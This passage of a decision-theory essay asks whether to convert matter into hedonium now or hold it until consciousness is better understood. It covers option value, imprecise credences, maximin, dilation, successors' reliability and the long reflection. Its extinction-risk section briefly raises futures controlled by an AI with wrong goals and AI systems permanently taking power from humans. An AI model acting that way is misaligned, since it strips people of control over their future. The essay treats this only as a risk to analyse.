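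Theories of consciousness differ on what counts as evidence. Shiller and colleagues point out that being made of biological neurons is strong evidence of consciousness on some theories and largely incidental on others. A theory's supporters can also explain away bad results. *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026) argues that an experiment should support a theory only at the level the experiment put at risk. The strongest objection it considers is that a success can properly support a theory's core even if a failure would mostly count against a fragile extra assumption.

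Bayes' rule allows a successful experiment to raise a credence more than a failed one lowers it. Take a theory with a credence of 0.6 that implies hedonium is conscious, and an experiment that succeeds 30% of the time if the theory is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Success raises the credence to 0.9, and failure lowers it to about 0.53. A supporter who raised their credence after a success but left it at 0.6 after a failure would break the rule. But even a supporter who follows the rule has no reason to wait for this experiment, because they would still convert at 0.53.

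### A range of credences

Some people think the evidence supports no single credence. Chandaria and colleagues warn against treating the spread in their assessments of language models as an established range for the probability. They also set aside views on which nobody could discover how experience depends on a system's organisation, so the full disagreement is wider. One response is to adopt a set of credences, say everything from 0.2 to 0.8, and ask which conclusions hold for all of them.

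Whether it is better to convert now or choose the other use now depends on which credence in the range is used, because the answer changes at 0.3. But if a complete answer is certain to arrive and holding loses nothing, holding is better at every credence in the range.

| Credence | Better act without news | QOV | Annual chance of an answer needed to justify holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Other use | 0.14 | 2.1 times the holding cost |
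| 0.3 | Either | 0.21 | 1.4 times |
| 0.6 | Convert | 0.12 | 5 times |
| 0.8 | Convert | 0.06 | 13 times |

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that the lowest value of a complete answer lies at an extreme point of the set of probabilities, while the highest may lie inside it. Here, checking only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 would give values of 0.14 and 0.06 and miss the value of 0.21 at a probability between them. In Iskandar's worked example, checking only the extremes gives a maximum of £349 when the true figure is £514. But the lowest value matters more for a decision about waiting. If the answer is certain to come after one year, holding is better at every probability in the range if the holding cost is below about 7%.

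The agreement disappears when an answer is unlikely. The last column of the table applies the break-even rule to each credence. With a holding cost of 0.1% and a 0.5% annual chance of an answer, someone with a credence below 0.6 should hold and someone with a higher credence should convert. If the annual chance is only 0.1%, acting now is better than holding at every credence in the range, but which act is best depends on the credence. A decision-maker who holds because they can't make up their mind is then making a mistake on every one of their credences.

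The agreement also ends when the evidence is weak. A single run of the 80% test is worth 0.064 at a credence of 0.2 but nothing at credences above about 0.63, because conversion would still be the better choice after a negative result.

The width of the range matters too. If it runs from 0.01 to 0.99, the annual chance of an answer must be about 330 times the holding cost for everyone within it to agree to hold. If it runs from 0 to 1, as it might for someone who thinks the evidence is uninformative, people at either end would reject any holding cost. The robust case for waiting therefore requires agreement that hedonium is neither almost certainly conscious nor almost certainly not.

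### Option value under ambiguity

When people can't settle on one probability, economists call the situation ambiguous or speak of Knightian uncertainty. They often assume that a cautious person then follows the maximin rule, which picks the act whose lowest expected value across the range of disputed probabilities is highest.

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) applies this rule to a firm that owns a patent and can build a factory now or next year. The firm thinks the probability of a boom lies in a range centred on one half, and it uses the lowest value in that range. Widening the range lowers the value of the patent, whereas an increase in ordinary risk, meaning a wider spread of possible profits, raises it. But both changes make the firm more likely to wait. A wider range of probabilities reduces the value of building now by more than it reduces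 the value of waiting, because a firm that waits can avoid building in a slump.

The same reasoning applies to conversion. With a 5% holding cost, a complete answer due in a year and a credence of exactly 0.6, holding is worth 0.084 more than converting. If the credence could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, converting is worth at least 0.40 and holding at least 0.551, so the gap between these minimums is 0.151. Part of the value of holding comes from the other use, which is worth the same whether or not hedonium would be conscious.

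Ambiguity can also make people act sooner. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, an early draft by Miao and Wang (2004), describes a project that costs 145, is worth 100 today and rises or falls by half in each of two periods. An investor who gives each direction a probability of one half should wait for two rises. An investor who thinks the probability of a rise could be as low as one quarter should invest after the first, when the project is worth 150, because a sure gain of 5 is better than the worst case from waiting. The published version, Miao and Wang (2011), concludes that ambiguity can speed up or delay action, depending on whether the payoff from acting or from waiting is more ambiguous.

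For hedonium, both the probability that it would be conscious and the chance that research will settle the question are disputed. Doubt about consciousness mostly affects the payoff from converting, and so favours waiting. Doubt about the pace of research affects only the payoff from waiting. Suppose a decision-maker has a definite credence of 0.6 that hedonium would be conscious and faces a holding cost of 1%, but thinks the annual chance of an answer could be anything from zero to 10%. Under maximin, they plan for zero and convert at once. Extreme caution about the pace of research therefore leads to an irreversible act that most people would call reckless.

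Two other papers extend QOV itself to ambiguity. Basili (1998), in *Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty*, adds a premium for preservation when information is imprecise. Basili and Fontini (2005), in *Quasi-option value under ambiguity*, assume an optimistic decision-maker and so take the highest value in the range. In their example, an offshore oil field with 50 million barrels, the range runs from $38.5 million to $38.9 million, so the choice of value hardly matters. They calculate both ends of the range with a formula for financial options, which makes the result closer to a real option value than to Arrow and Fisher's concept.

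The choice would matter a good deal for hedonium. For credences from 0.2 to 0.8, the highest QOV is 0.21, which occurs at a credence of 0.3. Someone who adds this 0.21 to the case for waiting while valuing conversion at a credence of 0.8 is using two credences at once, and will wait too long.

A maximin decision-maker can even value information more than they would at any single credence. Iskandar describes two acts that each yield 1 in one state and −1 in the other, with the good and bad states reversed between them. Without knowing the state, a maximin chooser can guarantee only −1, while a complete answer guarantees 1. The answer is therefore worth 2 to them, although it would be worth at most 1 at any single probability. The excess vanishes if they may toss a fair coin to choose between the acts, because that guarantees an average of zero in either state and reduces the answer's value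 to 1.

### When learning does harm

Good's theorem about free evidence can fail when credences are imprecise, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss picks an urn, and a bet on the next marble drawn from it pays 3 if it is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1. If a person who follows maximin learns which urn the coin picked, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so they refuse the bet and get nothing. Because they would refuse whichever urn it was, they would pay almost 1 beforehand not to be told.

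Statisticians call this widening "dilation." *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes a similar case in which a person knows the probability of some fact but has no idea how a signal relates to it. If the person takes the signal into account, they end up with no idea of the probability, whatever the signal is. If the fact was nearly certain to begin with, they do much better by ignoring the signal.

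Suppose a decision-maker is sure that exactly one of two hedonium designs would be conscious, one made of silicon and the other of living cells, but has no view about which. A coin toss has decided which design the engineers can build. Before learning the result, the decision-maker has a credence of 0.5 that the design would be conscious, so they convert the matter, for an expected value of 0.5. If they learn which design the coin picked, their credence widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, and under maximin they choose the other use, which is worth 0.3, or 0.2 less than they expected from converting without the information.

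This case is contrived, but Bradley and Steele show that disagreement within a group can have the same effect. They imagine a committee in which Mrs Black thinks all the black marbles are in one urn and Mr White thinks they are all in the other. If either could decide alone, they would first want to know which urn the coin picked. But both know that the committee will turn down the bet once its members disagree, so both would rather the committee didn't find out. A council of functionalists and biological naturalists might have the same reason to avoid an experiment that its members would interpret in opposite ways.

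A more permissive rule avoids the worst of this by allowing any act unless some other act is better at every credence in the range. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never requires a person to pay to avoid free evidence, though it can permit them to. Iskandar shows that a complete answer can't have negative value even under maximin. Only partial evidence can do harm, and research on consciousness mostly produces partial evidence.

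### When one theory has far more at stake

People also disagree about how valuable hedonium would be if it were conscious. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers the claim that the best possible use of resources is more than a thousand times as valuable as nearly all other likely uses. The evidence is thin. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations usually grow much more slowly than the stimuli that cause them, and few people in Forethought's informal polls would accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. None of this is strong evidence about minds that evolution did not design, and Forethought remains agnostic about the claim.

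A claim of this kind can determine both whether to convert and how soon, even if it is probably false. Suppose someone has 1% credence in a theory on which hedonium is worth 1,000, and otherwise thinks it is worth nothing. Converting then has an expected value of 10, compared with 0.3 for the other use. A complete answer has a quasi-option value of about 0.3, so waiting is worthwhile only if the annual chance of an answer is more than about 34 times the holding cost.

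The calculation assumes a common scale of value across moral theories, but the theories do not provide one. Suppose hedonium is certainly conscious, and we are unsure only whether to accept hedonism or a rival view. Under hedonism, hedonium is worth 120 times as much as ordinary human lives; under the rival view, only ordinary lives have value. If we assume that an ordinary life is worth the same under both theories, conversion is better at any credence in hedonism above 0.8%. If we instead assume that each theory's best outcome is worth the same amount compared with nothing, conversion is better only at a credence above 50%. Forethought lists both methods and three others, and reports that philosophers have no consensus on which is right or whether such comparisons are meaningful.

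Forethought argues against letting extreme theories dominate. If a view on which the best use is a thousand times better than the rest deserves attention, so does one on which it is a hundred thousand times better, or ten billion. It would be hard to justify lowering credence in these views as fast as the stakes rise. But if credence falls more slowly than that, each view adds more to the expected value than the one before, and the total has no finite value. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such calculations fanaticism. Forethought takes the result as a sign that these methods of comparison give too much weight to theories on which enormous value is at stake.

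Another reply is that total value has an upper limit, so no theory can assign an arbitrarily large value to an outcome. Forethought objects that the value of our choices would then depend on how much good exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. The limit may not change decisions, since against a large enough background every act makes only a small difference, and small differences add up in the ordinary way. A limit on badness is also hard to believe, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If goodness has a limit and badness does not, a slight chance that hedonium would suffer can outweigh any amount of pleasure, so an extreme possibility still decides the matter, but now against conversion.

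Some philosophers avoid comparing theories' scales of value by acting on whichever theory they find most credible, however high the stakes are under the others. The choice then depends on how theories are counted, since hedonism could lose its lead simply because hedonists split into two schools.

### Rules that need no answer

If the question will never be answered, a decision-maker can still divide the matter between hedonium and the other use. The minimax regret rule supports doing so. A plan's regret is how much less it achieves than the best plan would have achieved given the facts, and the rule is to choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest.

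Suppose someone converts a share *x* of the matter and puts the rest to its other use. Their regret is 0.7(1 − *x*) if hedonium is conscious, because they should have converted everything, and 0.3*x* if it isn't, because they should have converted nothing. The two regrets are equal when *x* is 0.7.

| Plan | Value if conscious | Value if not | Expected value at 0.6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
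| Convert everything (expected value) | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Convert 70% (minimax regret) | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Convert nothing (maximin) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Hold for a certain answer in one year, at a 5% cost | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.684 | 0.05 |

The rows for maximin and minimax regret use no credence. If credences range from 0.2 to 0.8, maximin still recommends converting nothing, because at a credence of 0.2 conversion is worth less than 0.3. Minimax regret recommends converting 83% if regret is measured against the best choice at each credence.

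Converting 70% leaves a regret of 0.21 whatever the truth is, so its expected regret is 0.21 at every credence. When holding is free, QOV is the lowest expected regret achievable without an answer, so it cannot exceed 0.21. It reaches 0.21 at a credence of 0.3, where no plan has a lower expected regret.

Converting 70% of the matter is a hedge, but it does not keep an option open, because it commits all of the matter at once. The hedge limits how bad the outcome can be even if nobody ever learns whether hedonium is conscious, but at a credence of 0.6 it lowers the expected value by 0.09. Holding commits none of the matter and is worthwhile only if an answer may come. In the last row of the table, holding has the highest expected value and by far the smallest regret. Maximin without a credence still rules it out, because if hedonium is not conscious, the year of waiting has lowered the value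 of the other use from 0.30 to 0.285.

Minimax regret is very sensitive to the values used, though it sounds moderate. If conscious hedonium were worth 30 instead of 1, the share to convert would rise from 70% to 99%. The rule therefore gives no protection against a theory that assigns hedonium enormous value, however implausible the theory is. If a failed conversion would produce suffering, with a value of −1, the share would fall from 70% to 35%, whether the chance of that suffering is one in ten or one in a billion.

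### Divided resources and fixed reserves

Perhaps no one will ever be able to choose what share of all reachable matter to convert into hedonium. Forethought thinks groups with different values may divide space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. Because star systems may be easy to defend, this first division could last indefinitely. Some groups might make hedonium and others never would, so even if hedonium is extremely valuable, the future could contain anything from almost none to almost all of the possible value.

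The result would look like a hedge, though nobody would have chosen its size. If groups that favour conversion controlled 40% of the matter and the rest went to the other use, the average value per unit would be 0.58 if hedonium is conscious and 0.18 if it isn't. Raising that share to 41% would add 0.007 in the first case and lose 0.003 in the second. Forethought emphasises that small shifts like this can matter at such a scale, and that people may be able to influence them before settlement begins. Dividing the matter is less reassuring if some groups produce something bad, such as minds that suffer, because the good done elsewhere doesn't prevent that harm.

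A fixed reserve is simpler, because people can agree on one without agreeing about probabilities. The astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed in 2019 that humanity should use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while its economy keeps growing exponentially. They chose this fraction to leave time to change course. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles about every 20 years, so once it has used one-eighth of the materials, it is three doublings, or about 60 years, from using everything.

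The proposed one-eighth limit concerns mining and wilderness, but machines that copied themselves while converting matter would also grow exponentially. In the running example, no expected-value calculation would produce this limit, because the best plan is to convert either everything or nothing. The argument for a limit is that people converting matter exponentially may not notice a mistake until most of it is gone.

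The value of such a reserve depends on what people are later allowed to do with it. If they can use the reserved seven-eighths once an answer arrives that removes all uncertainty, and waiting loses nothing, the whole is worth 1/8 × 0.60 + 7/8 × 0.72 = 0.705, nearly all of the available 0.72. If the rule protects the reserve forever, the answer can't change what happens to it, so its QOV is zero. Permanent protection then has to be justified by the value of the wilderness itself.

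## Whether later decision-makers would use what is learned

Someone who keeps matter unconverted for centuries leaves the final choice to other people, or to AIs acting for them. The models assume that these later decision-makers have the same aims as the person who waited, and better information. That assumption is reasonable for a firm that waits a year to learn a price, but doubtful for a civilisation that waits a thousand years for an answer about consciousness. The conversion calculations below again use assumed numbers for illustration.

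### A change of values is not information

Later people might decline to make hedonium because researchers have found that it feels nothing, which would save matter from being wasted. They might also decline because they no longer care whether machines feel pleasure. In that case they would decline even if hedonium were conscious, getting a value of 0.3 instead of 1.

A person who expected evidence to raise their credence would already have raised it, but values can drift in a direction everyone foresees. Suppose someone predicts that in 500 years almost everybody will find artificial pleasure distasteful. If they think better arguments will cause this, they should already value hedonium less. If they think fashion will cause it, the prediction is evidence only about how people are likely to use the matter, not about what pleasure is worth. Either way, the expected shift is not a reason to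 wait.

Moral arguments whose outcome nobody can yet predict are worth waiting for. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill discussed a theory on which variety is valuable in itself and further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. If later people found good reasons to accept this theory, they would have learned that converting a galaxy into identical blissful minds would create much less value than the running example assumes.

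Some environmental economists treat changing preferences as a source of option value. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives a motive for conservation from uncertainty about what people will want later, and *Uncertain future preferences and conservation* (Chichilnisky, Beltratti and Heal, 1998) considers the harm that irreversible losses do to later generations. Conserving for this reason makes sense for a planner who wants later people to have whatever they turn out to want, because their preferences are among the facts the planner needs to know. But someone who wants as much pleasure as possible has no such reason to defer to people who want something else.

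The proof that quasi-option value (QOV) is never negative also assumes that later decision-makers share the aims of the person who waited. Suppose they want hedonium's machines for ordinary computing but refuse to build anything that can feel. If they don't know whether the machines would feel, they choose the other use, worth 0.3. If they find out, there is a 0.6 chance that the machines would feel and they still choose the other use, and a 0.4 chance that the machines would not feel and they build them, which is worth 0 to the person who waited. The expected value to that person is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18, which is 0.12 lower than if they had not found out.

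### Successors who are merely impatient

Even a small difference in aims can weaken the case for waiting. *Rural land development under hyperbolic discounting* (Di Corato, 2016) models a landowner who can keep collecting an uncertain rent or sell the land irreversibly to a developer. The model treats the owner as a sequence of "selves". Each self gives less weight to everything that happens after its own time and cannot bind the next. This owner sells sooner than one with consistent preferences, and sooner still if they foresee that later selves will be impatient too.

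For example, suppose a developer will always pay 100 for the land, the discount rate is 4%, and the rent has no trend and a volatility of 20%. Di Corato's formulas imply that an owner with consistent preferences should sell when the yearly rent falls to 2. Suppose instead that each self lasts 12.5 years on average and values everything afterwards at 30% less. An owner who wrongly expects later selves to be patient sells when the rent falls to about 2.94, and one who correctly expects them to be impatient sells at about 3.06.

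Di Corato reports a similar result for three generations who care imperfectly about one another and must decide when to cut a forest. Schosser (2016), in *Time (in)consistency and real options*, finds that inconsistent preferences change the timing of an investment only under quite specific conditions, and that access to capital markets often makes them irrelevant. This offers little reassurance about conversion, because no market trades the value of conscious hedonium. If each generation distrusts the next, each has a reason to convert the matter before handing it over.

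### The objection from extinction risk

Philosophers have argued about unreliable successors mainly in connection with human extinction. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, quotes Bostrom and MacAskill on the value of keeping humanity's options open. They argue that if we are unsure whether the future will be good, we can preserve civilisation now and let our descendants decide. Our descendants could still choose to die out, but nobody could bring humanity back.

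*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that people in the worst futures would be unlikely to use the option of ending their civilisation. They would need to recognise that it was doing more harm than good, care enough to end it, and coordinate well enough to succeed. A civilisation capable of all this would probably not have become so terrible.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz apply the same reasoning to space settlement. Later people would need better values, better judgement about the consequences or more willingness to act on moral reasons to make a better decision than we could. They would have to meet a high standard on all three to refrain from settling space because it would be wrong. People that good would probably settle space in a fairly good way anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from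 futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI with the wrong goals, who would not use the option to refrain.

They illustrate this with invented values for space settlement, giving each of the four cases a probability of one quarter:

| Correct moral view | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating good matters too | −5 | 100 |

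The average is −3.75. If good agents can refrain, they replace the −10 with 0, which raises the average by 2.5. If indifferent agents also refrained whenever settlement would be harmful, the average would rise by 28.75, more than ten times as much. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at only 0.07 in a separate model where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9.

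Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, considers the question from moral views that prioritize preventing suffering. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before compassionate people gain control, rather than from mistakes that careful people make after years of thought. Leaving the prevention of suffering to later generations would therefore work only in futures where compassionate people are in control, which are the futures that need it least.

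DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes two ways people could lose control. They might settle space before thinking enough about their values, and the distances between settlements could then prevent them from coordinating. AI systems might also permanently take power from humans. In either case, the option would be lost even if humans survived.

### Why option value still counts for something

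These critics still give option value some weight. Gloor thinks it makes reducing extinction risk "quite a bit" more important, though not overwhelmingly so. One reason is that people would still have some risks of suffering to reduce, even after long reflection. They would also know more about the world, and might discover a consideration that changed which risks seemed worst. And if many of them came to believe that creating good matters as much as preventing harm, the future might be better by that standard than it looks now.

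Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that option value is larger when our uncertainty is mostly about which moral view is right, and smaller when it is mostly about whether later people will be altruistic. Deferring to successors can resolve doubts about morality if they are good, but not doubts about whether they will be good.

A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* thinks the option value argument works best when one's own future self will choose, although even that person might become selfish or corrupt. Humanity as a whole is a very different agent and might accept terrible suffering for the sake of other goals. Another commenter objects that the title could mislead people into thinking that keeping options open never works, when the post is about preventing extinction.

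### How far the objection applies to conversion

The objection is weaker for conversion because even wise and generous people can be wrong about consciousness, and might fill a galaxy with machines that feel nothing while trying to build hedonium. Learning whether the machines are conscious would therefore be worth 0.12 per unit even in futures run by good people, who in the extinction debate supposedly have little need of the option.

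Preventing extinction also allows later agents to exist, including bad ones, whereas holding matter in reserve only affects what they have to work with. Acting well on what is learned may require less sacrifice than ending a civilisation or giving up space, because later people need only choose between two uses for the reserve.

Later decision-makers may have to give up something to create hedonium, because its pleasure goes to new minds, while the same matter could support the decision-makers themselves. Self-interested successors would keep the matter for their own use whatever researchers had found. Malicious successors might do far worse, and a large reserve of unconverted matter would let them do more harm. Converting the matter today avoids both outcomes if later people leave the hedonium alone.

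### How likely good use must be

Suppose that holding is free and an answer about consciousness is certain to arrive. Write *w* for the probability that later decision-makers use the answer well, and *m* for the value of a unit if they misuse it. Holding is worth 0.72*w* + *m*(1 − *w*), which exceeds the 0.60 from converting now when

*w* > (0.60 − *m*)/(0.72 − *m*).

| What misuse would mean | Value per unit | Chance of good use needed |
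|---|---|---|
| Converting whatever the answer is | 0.60 | Anything above zero |
| Choosing the other use whatever the answer is | 0.30 | 71% |
| Wasting the matter | 0 | 83% |
| Producing suffering as intense as hedonium's pleasure | −1 | 93% |

These are demanding requirements, because good use gains only 0.12 over converting now, while misuse can lose much more. If good use requires good values, good judgement and enough willpower, and each independently has a 90% chance, the chance of all three is 73%. This chance is barely enough if misuse means choosing the other use, and too low if it means wasting the matter.

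Weaker evidence further raises the chance of good use needed to justify holding. If the only evidence will be a single run of the test that is right 80% of the time, the required chance is 96% when misused matter yields 0.3, and 98% when it yields nothing. Someone who expects weak evidence and doubts their successors therefore has a strong reason to convert now.

The possibility of suffering has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with a 0.1 chance that hedonium would suffer, converting now was worth 0.5, while holding with full information was still worth 0.72. The required chance of good use then falls to 48% if misused matter yields 0.3 and 69% if it yields nothing. At a credence of 0.2, the other use is the best immediate act, so successors who would choose it whatever they learn are no reason to avoid holding.

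All these figures assume that hedonium would survive under bad successors. If such successors had a 50% chance of dismantling it and misusing the matter before it produced any significant pleasure, converting now would protect less, and the thresholds of 71% and 83% would fall to 56% and 71%.

When the answer has no fixed date, a longer wait gives people with other aims more time to take control. If they have a small probability *v* of doing so each year and would waste the matter, *v* has the same effect as the annual risk of losing the reserve, so holding is worthwhile only if the annual chance of resolution is at least about 5*v*. If they would choose the other use, about 2.5*v* is enough, because that use still yields half of what conversion is expected to yield. If *v* is 0.1%, the required chances are 0.5% and 0.25%.

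### The long reflection

Nobody can convert a planet yet, so anyone who cares about hedonium already depends on later decision-makers. In the running example, if misused matter goes to the other use, raising the chance of good use from 60% to 80% increases the value of holding from 0.552 to 0.636. Holding then becomes better than converting, even though nobody has learned anything more about consciousness.

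MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection" that might raise the chance that later decision-makers would use what is learned. In Ord's version, humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a very low level and keep it there, then take time to work out what it values before taking bold, irreversible steps. Suggested lengths run from centuries to millions of years. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years before a decision such as whether to spread to the stars. Whether to convert matter on a large scale would be the same kind of decision.

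Critics doubt that people could reach such a state or leave it safely. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, questions whether anyone could eliminate the major risks without first making momentous, irreversible decisions. The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* gives examples, such as decisions about global government and enhancing human minds, which people were supposed to settle by reflecting.

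*Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) argues that ordinary choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. A long reflection that prevented such changes for centuries would take something like a world government, with much more intrusive powers than preventing nuclear war or pandemics requires. People might grow so used to a static world that they never agreed to end it. A reflection that never ended would waste the matter that could have been converted, however good the intentions behind it.

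The quality of the thinking might also suffer. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries that restrictions on physical progress would make people less rational and less capable of moral progress.

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* includes the reply that a society could allow changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as it kept searching for the truth and forbade changes that were impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answers that reversibility depends on cost and coordination, and that at a high enough cost, perhaps everything except total extinction can be reversed. His criticism is strongest against a plan to prevent nearly all lasting change. He accepts that people might temporarily slow change in a few areas to think about especially important actions. Delaying large-scale conversion would be such a restriction, and the rest of society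 could keep changing.

A narrow delay would give later people more time to learn, but it wouldn't make them wise or generous. The extra time helps only if they are likely to use what they learn well.

### Viatopia

MacAskill's more recent proposal focuses more on the character of the society that makes the decision. *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) defines viatopia as a stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one version of viatopia. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and with protopianism, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time.

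The provisional list of what viatopia might need includes scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. It also includes keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and organising debate so that better arguments win over time. Some of these would help people answer the question about consciousness, and others would make them more likely to act well on the answer.

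In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compares the aim to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a process for making decisions instead of a particular outcome. He thinks any single person or group in complete control would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflecting. People with total power are also less likely to reflect well, because they no longer have equals who push back. A decision-maker who wants to leave matter unconverted should therefore care about how many people will share control of it and how long they will have to think.

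The proposal is still too general to show how much it would raise the chance of good use. Preserving options also preserves bad ones, and the list includes making the new institutions hard to overturn, which could entrench their mistakes. Charbel Raphael points out in a forum comment that shared values usually emerge from history rather than design, but also cites the UN Charter as an example of alignment without uniformity.

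A commenter on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, a forum copy of the essay, suggests that competitive markets, with taxes to correct their failures, might be the best route to viatopia. Another commenter replies that an efficient market can leave billions of people in poverty, so reaching viatopia may depend mostly on redistribution. Hedonium poses a further problem for markets because minds that do not yet exist cannot pay to be created.

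The first commenter also asks when viatopianism and protopianism would recommend different actions. They may differ on whether to hold matter for possible conversion. Leaving a distant planet uncommitted solves no urgent problem, so a protopian has little reason to do it, whereas someone aiming for viatopia might do it to keep more futures possible.
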